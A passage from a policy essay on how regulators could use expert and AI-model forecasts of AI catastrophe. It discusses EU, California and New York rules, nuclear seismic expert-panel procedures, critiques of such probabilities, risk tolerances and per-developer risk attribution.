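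Logical consistency across dates and levels of harm is easy to check automatically. AIRO's published medians are consistent across dates, and its AI risks never exceed its risks from all causes. A model that sees all the dates together can easily put its probabilities in order, so asking about each date in a separate session is a better test. Conditional forecasts allow a harder test. If a model gives 0.47% overall and 0.6% for above-median AI progress, it must give 0.34% for below-median progress, because the two cases are equally likely and their probabilities must average 0.47%.

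Finally, a user can withhold evidence from the models and see how the forecast changes. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI agents and the hacking tests, predictions that had been accurate became useless. For AIRO, the obvious experiment is to block every page that gives a probability of AI catastrophe. This can't remove what the models learned in training, but if the 2050 figure fell from 6% to 2%, the user would know that much of it came from other people's numbers. A regulator running an open-weight model on a secure computer could also add evidence, such as a developer's confidential test results, and see how far the estimate moved without disclosing the results.

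## What a regulator can do with the number

A regulator needs a lawful way to use a panel's estimate, whether people or AI models produced it. No current rule requires anyone to ask a panel how likely an AI catastrophe is, and no regulator appears to have based a decision on such a probability. But some current rules would allow a regulator to use one.

### What current rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and the drafting chairs assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes this commitment: "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." The estimate can be a number, a score such as "moderate", or a table entry such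 as "probability: unlikely". Developers can therefore comply without giving a probability that a regulator could compare with a panel's.

The Code's suggested methods for gathering "model-independent information", meaning evidence that doesn't come from testing the model, include "forecasting of general trends" and "expert interviews and/or panels". Its examples of trends are computing power, data and energy use, so a catastrophe panel fits better under expert panels. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and they may base this estimate on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers".

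In both cases the developer picks the experts, words the question and decides how much the answer counts. The AI Office, which supervises these rules for the European Commission, could make the process more independent by commissioning a panel itself and sending every signatory the same result. When signatories list the risks their model might pose, they must take into account relevant information from the Office or its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and they must use what they gathered at that stage when they estimate the probability of harm, so a developer could disagree with the panel's result but couldn't ignore it. The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods of estimating risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on what those are, so the Office has some freedom to promote a good one.

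California's SB 53 requires less. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers with frontier models and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they identify dangerous capabilities. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. None of these documents has to include a probability. The framework must cover the use of third parties to assess risk. A panel could be one of them, but again the developer would choose it. The internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so an outside panel couldn't expect to read them.

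New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and similar duties. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators write that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but developers don't have to put a number on that scale. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations, potentially with additional reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). These regulations may be the easiest way for an American regulator to ask every large developer for the probability of the same harm by the same date, since they might not need a new law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise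 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### How nuclear regulators use expert judgement on earthquakes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decades of experience with panels that disagree about rare disasters. By the end of the 1980s it had two large studies of the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, one done for the NRC by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the other for the industry by the Electric Power Research Institute. Both relied on expert panels. Their mean estimates for many sites were far apart, but their medians were closer. One of Livermore's five experts on ground motion had raised the Livermore means considerably.

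The NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its 1997 report concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural rather than scientific. The committee wanted each study to represent the centre, body and range of the views that informed specialists would hold if they had all examined the evidence, rather than have experts vote or reach agreement. The NRC's later guidance uses the phrase "technically defensible interpretations", so studies include a model because of the evidence for it, not the number of people who believe it.

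The procedure separates jobs that the 2022 tournament gave to the same people:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data or a method without arguing for a conclusion |
| Proponent expert | Argues for a particular model |
| Evaluator expert | Tests the competing models against the data, including any model they favoured before |
| Integrator | Builds a probability distribution that covers the defensible views, and takes responsibility for it |
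| Peer reviewer | Follows the study from the start and checks both the evidence and the procedure |

One person can have more than one role but must always make clear which one they are playing. The integrators usually record the result as a logic tree, in which each branch is an alternative model with a weight and a written justification.

There are four levels of effort. At Level 1, a small team works mainly from the published literature. At Level 2, the team also contacts the people whose data and models it uses. Level 3 adds formal workshops, where proponents defend their models in front of the team, each other and the reviewers. At Level 4, several experts or teams each build a complete assessment, and a facilitator combines them. The NRC's guidance recommends Level 3 or 4 for nuclear plants, and such studies can take years.

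An AI panel could copy most of this. Worried safety researchers and sceptical economists would serve as proponents, and evaluators less attached to either side would set the weights and defend them to reviewers. An official could then cite written reasons, which a median doesn't provide. But the evaluators would have a great deal of power, and people would argue about who should be appointed.

The procedure can't supply the data that seismologists have. Instruments record thousands of small earthquakes, and near New Madrid, Missouri, geologists can date large ones from before written records by studying sand that the shaking forced up through the ground. Earthquake frequency also falls with size in a regular way. A region with ten earthquakes a year of at least magnitude 3 can expect about one a year of at least magnitude 4 and about one every thousand years of at least magnitude 7. Experts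 all start from this pattern, though they still argue about how far to extend it.

LEAP's forecasts imply a very different curve for AI. The median expert gives a 62% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 2% chance of a catastrophe. If events happen at random, these correspond to expected counts of 0.97 and 0.02, a ratio of 48. The two death tolls are about seven factors of ten apart, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event only about 1.7 times rarer. The true figure is probably lower, because some events would qualify through damage alone. The experts evidently don't think of a catastrophe as a larger ordinary accident, and if they are right, a regulator can't learn much about catastrophes by counting ordinary accidents.

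Incident counts are still worth collecting. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours. In July, the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed how information about real-world use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A future panel could at least start from a common list of incidents. But unlike the frequency of earthquakes, the risk from AI changes with regulation, so even a long record would need careful interpretation.

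The European Food Safety Authority has a cheaper model. Its 2014 guidance on expert elicitation has different people frame the question and run the elicitation, and it describes three methods, which are a facilitated workshop, a Delphi survey and Cooke's performance weighting. Its later guidance on uncertainty assigns fixed probability ranges to phrases. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 10%, which is probably higher than most readers of Anthropic's risk report would assume. The lowest category runs from 0% to 1%, so an AI regulator would have to add several more below it.

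### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to any use of these forecasts in public policy, though not to forecasting as research. Their 2024 essay has roughly these steps:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a probability isn't a reason unless someone can explain where it came from.
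2. Past events can't justify a probability of AI extinction, because none is similar enough. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI.
3. Theory can't justify one either. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts and calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics.
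4. That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the 75th percentile of the AI experts' answers on extinction was at least a hundred times the 25th percentile of the superforecasters'.
5. A good record can't rescue these judgements, because no practical test would expose a forecaster who greatly exaggerates tiny probabilities.
6. The errors probably lean upwards, since people who fear AI are more likely to study it, and a high estimate can be a way of showing commitment to the cause.

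They conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development.

Much of this is right, but the claim about records is too strong. To support it, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the better forecaster getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough for either score.

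No panel will answer 100,000 questions, so nobody can check whether a one-in-a-million forecast should have been one in a thousand. Larger errors on larger probabilities are much easier to catch. Take the 2022 medians for catastrophe by 2100. A forecaster who habitually gave the AI experts' 12% to events that happen 2.13% of the time, as the superforecasters' median implies, would face evidence of about ten to one against them after some 35 unrelated questions. (It would still take an argument to show that the same habit affects their forecasts about AI.)

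One of their reasons for expecting inflated estimates is also weaker than it looks. They say an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so severely. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean. If a forecaster thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the mean is 0.505%. In ratio terms, that is much closer to 1% than to 0.01%, but it is also the correct figure for calculating expected harm.

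The most common reply is that a decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose a rule would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a regulator values each of 800 million lives at $1 million, far below the usual American figure. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly risk exceeds the break-even level in this table.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Break-even yearly risk |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.25 in 10,000 |
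| $200 billion | 5 in 10,000 |
| $1 trillion | 25 in 10,000 |

Converted to yearly risks, the medians for 2100 are about 3 in 10,000 for the 2022 superforecasters, 7 for LEAP's experts and 16 for the 2022 AI experts. Any of the three would justify the $10 billion rule, and none would justify the $1 trillion rule. Whether the $200 billion rule is justified depends on which median is used. A regulator who rejects the $10 billion rule must think that the risk is below 1 in 40,000 a year, that the rule wouldn't halve it, or that this way of weighing costs against lives is flawed.

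Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answthat the calculation shows why such numbers are dangerous. With 800 million lives at stake, even a made-up probability can justify almost anything, and "halve the risk" is another guess on top of the first. A reader commenting on the essay also noted that policymakers need to estimate a measure's effect, but the AI risk without mitigation is hard to estimate because companies make their products controllable for commercial reasons too.

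Forecasters have replied that numbers make people accountable. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written in 2024 by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities let others track who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they complement scenario planning and qualitative predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, because they support forecasting AI milestones. However, panels have since made some of their worst errors on milestone forecasts.

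Ranges and conditional forecasts may withstand the criticism better than a single probability does. An official who distrusts both 1% and 5% can still learn from a panel that expects rapid progress to multiply the risk by five, or safeguards to remove most of an increase. The official can then prepare measures that take effect only if the dangerous condition appears. Another reader of the essay added that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would increase it, and that a policy should do reasonably well whether the risk is high or negligible.

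Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what people want these forecasts for. Many predictions are small talk, or attempts to win attention or a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help. Harford retells the story of planners at a mainframe manufacturer who forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. In the same way, a government can't decide from a yearly risk of 7 in 10,000 whether to stockpile vaccines, protect power grids or inspect AI companies. A panel has to estimate the probability of each route to disaster before its answer is much use for that decision.

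Harford also puts the AI forecasters' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at less than 5%, although their median was 6% when the dashboard launched in September. Both figures may be correct, because the dashboard changes weekly. But under a rule with a 5% limit, the risk would have become acceptable within weeks, perhaps without any change in the world.

### Comparing the estimates with a risk tolerance

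A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm that a regulator will accept. An illustrative tolerance is 1 in 10,000 a year. The table shows each group's median probability of AI catastrophe as an average yearly risk per 10,000, from the survey to the end of the year given.

| Group | To 2030 | To 2050 | To 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 4.1 | 18 | 16 |
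| LEAP's experts, 2026 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 6.9 |

All three groups' long-run estimates exceed the tolerance, and that agreement is more useful than the gap between them suggests. But the superforecasters' estimate for the period to 2030 is only about a tenth of the tolerance. The dashboard's AI models gave exactly 1 in 10,000 for the year to September 2027. A regulator deciding about this year's models should give the most weight to the near-term estimates, and to the longer-term ones when deciding whether to build up an inspectorate over the next decade.

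The regulator also has to say whether the tolerance applies to each developer or to all of them together. One in 10,000 a year is the NRC's benchmark for severe damage to the core of a single reactor. The United States has more than 90 reactors, so every one could meet the benchmark and there would still be nearly a 1% chance each year of core damage somewhere in the country. If five developers shared LEAP's worldwide 7 in 10,000 equally, each would be responsible for 1.4 in 10,000 and exceed the tolerance. If the same total risk were split among 15 developers, each would be responsible for about 0.5 in 10,000 and meet it.

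A tolerance for individual risk gives another answer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. At LEAP's rate, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity adds 0.7 in 10,000 to the average person's yearly risk of death, just under that limit. Few people would find this reassuring, because they object to losing 800 million people at once for reasons beyond their own risk of dying. A tolerance for AI catastrophe should therefore limit the probability of the event itself, and should probably be much lower than a benchmark for reactor damage that might kill nobody.

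### Asking about each developer

None of these figures shows how much of the risk comes from each developer. A panel could estimate each company's yearly risk separately, but the numbers would be too small to judge with any confidence. An easier question is, "If an AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2031, what is the probability that this company's models materially contributed?" The answers may add up to more than 100%, since several companies could contribute to the same catastrophe.

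Suppose the panel answers 30% for company A and 10% for company B. Multiplying by the yearly risk for all AI gives:

| Source of the overall risk | Overall, per 10,000 | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| LEAP's experts, 2026 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 16 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Company A is three times as risky as company B in every row. But neither company exceeds the tolerance in the top row, only A does in the middle row, and both do in the bottom row. So the panel might give the regulator a usable ranking and a reason to inspect company A first without showing whether either company is acceptably safe.

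Even the ranking could be misleading. Panellists rely mostly on what companies have published, so a developer that searches millions of transcripts and discloses four break-ins may look more dangerous than one that never searched. If a poor ranking had consequences, companies would disclose less. Published test results don't reliably show which developer is more dangerous either. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological risk evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

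A regulator could reduce these problems by requiring the same tests and disclosures from every company, then giving panellists a standard file on each one. A random half of the panel could see the files without company names. If company A's share fell from 30% to 15% when its name was missing, half of the original answer would have come from its reputation. Reputation may contain real information about a company's management, but the regulator should know how much it is relying on reputation. Each company should also be able to correct factual errors in its file before the panel sees it.

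The question would still miss some kinds of responsibility. A company that releases a powerful model early might push its rivals to cut their safety testing, and a rival's model might then cause the disaster.

### Which uses the estimate can support

The estimate is most useful as a baseline for the whole sector. A regulator can use it to compare AI with other hazards, see whether concern is growing, and judge roughly how much to spend on prevention. As with the $10 billion rule, the estimate can be far off and still be good enough for these decisions. California's Department of Technology could use it in the recommendations it must make each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. In Europe, the chairs who drafted the Code complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI and thinking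 about what it means for the Office's work. They recommended a foresight unit, which would be a sensible place for a standing panel.

A panel can also serve as **a check on developers' claims** if the regulator persuades developers to give numbers. If company A puts its yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 and the panel's figures imply 21 in 100,000, the regulator can ask whether they disagree about what the model can do, how well the safeguards work or how much harm would follow. The disagreement isn't evidence of dishonesty. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith, and a panel with less information than the company could rarely prove that a statement was unreasonable. The EU Code also requires developers to describe the foreseeable conditions in which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold. A panel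 could forecast when those conditions will arise, and would build up a track record by doing so.

Large uncertainty can justify demanding access to models. The European Commission has been able to request information and access to models since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A request for access burdens a developer far less than a ban, so it needs less justification, and the regulator doesn't have to believe the panel's exact number. The regulator could announce in advance that it will ask for a test whenever a fact that only the developer can check would change the panel's estimate at least threefold. In the biosecurity study, the virology capability changed the estimate fivefold. SB 53 mostly provides California with summaries and incident reports, so an American regulator might have to ask developers to cooperate voluntarily.

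**Approval of a single model** is the weakest use of the number, though governments may soon have to make such decisions. Negotiators in the US Senate want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under a House bill from July, *The Frontier Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), licensed outside bodies would assess whether developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP forecasters who expected an early government restriction on a model's release pointed to the Commission's new powers. Those who expected a later one thought that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company can release it.

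If a government blocked a company's AI model, the company would be entitled to a better reason than the median opinion of people who had never tested it. A more defensible arrangement would follow the earthquake studies, in which experts built a single model of earthquake sources for the whole central and eastern United States. Each nuclear plant there combines that model with measurements of its own ground. Regulators could likewise use a panel's conditional estimates of harm for every new AI model and combine them with evaluators' test results, so that all developers would face the same assumptions about harm.
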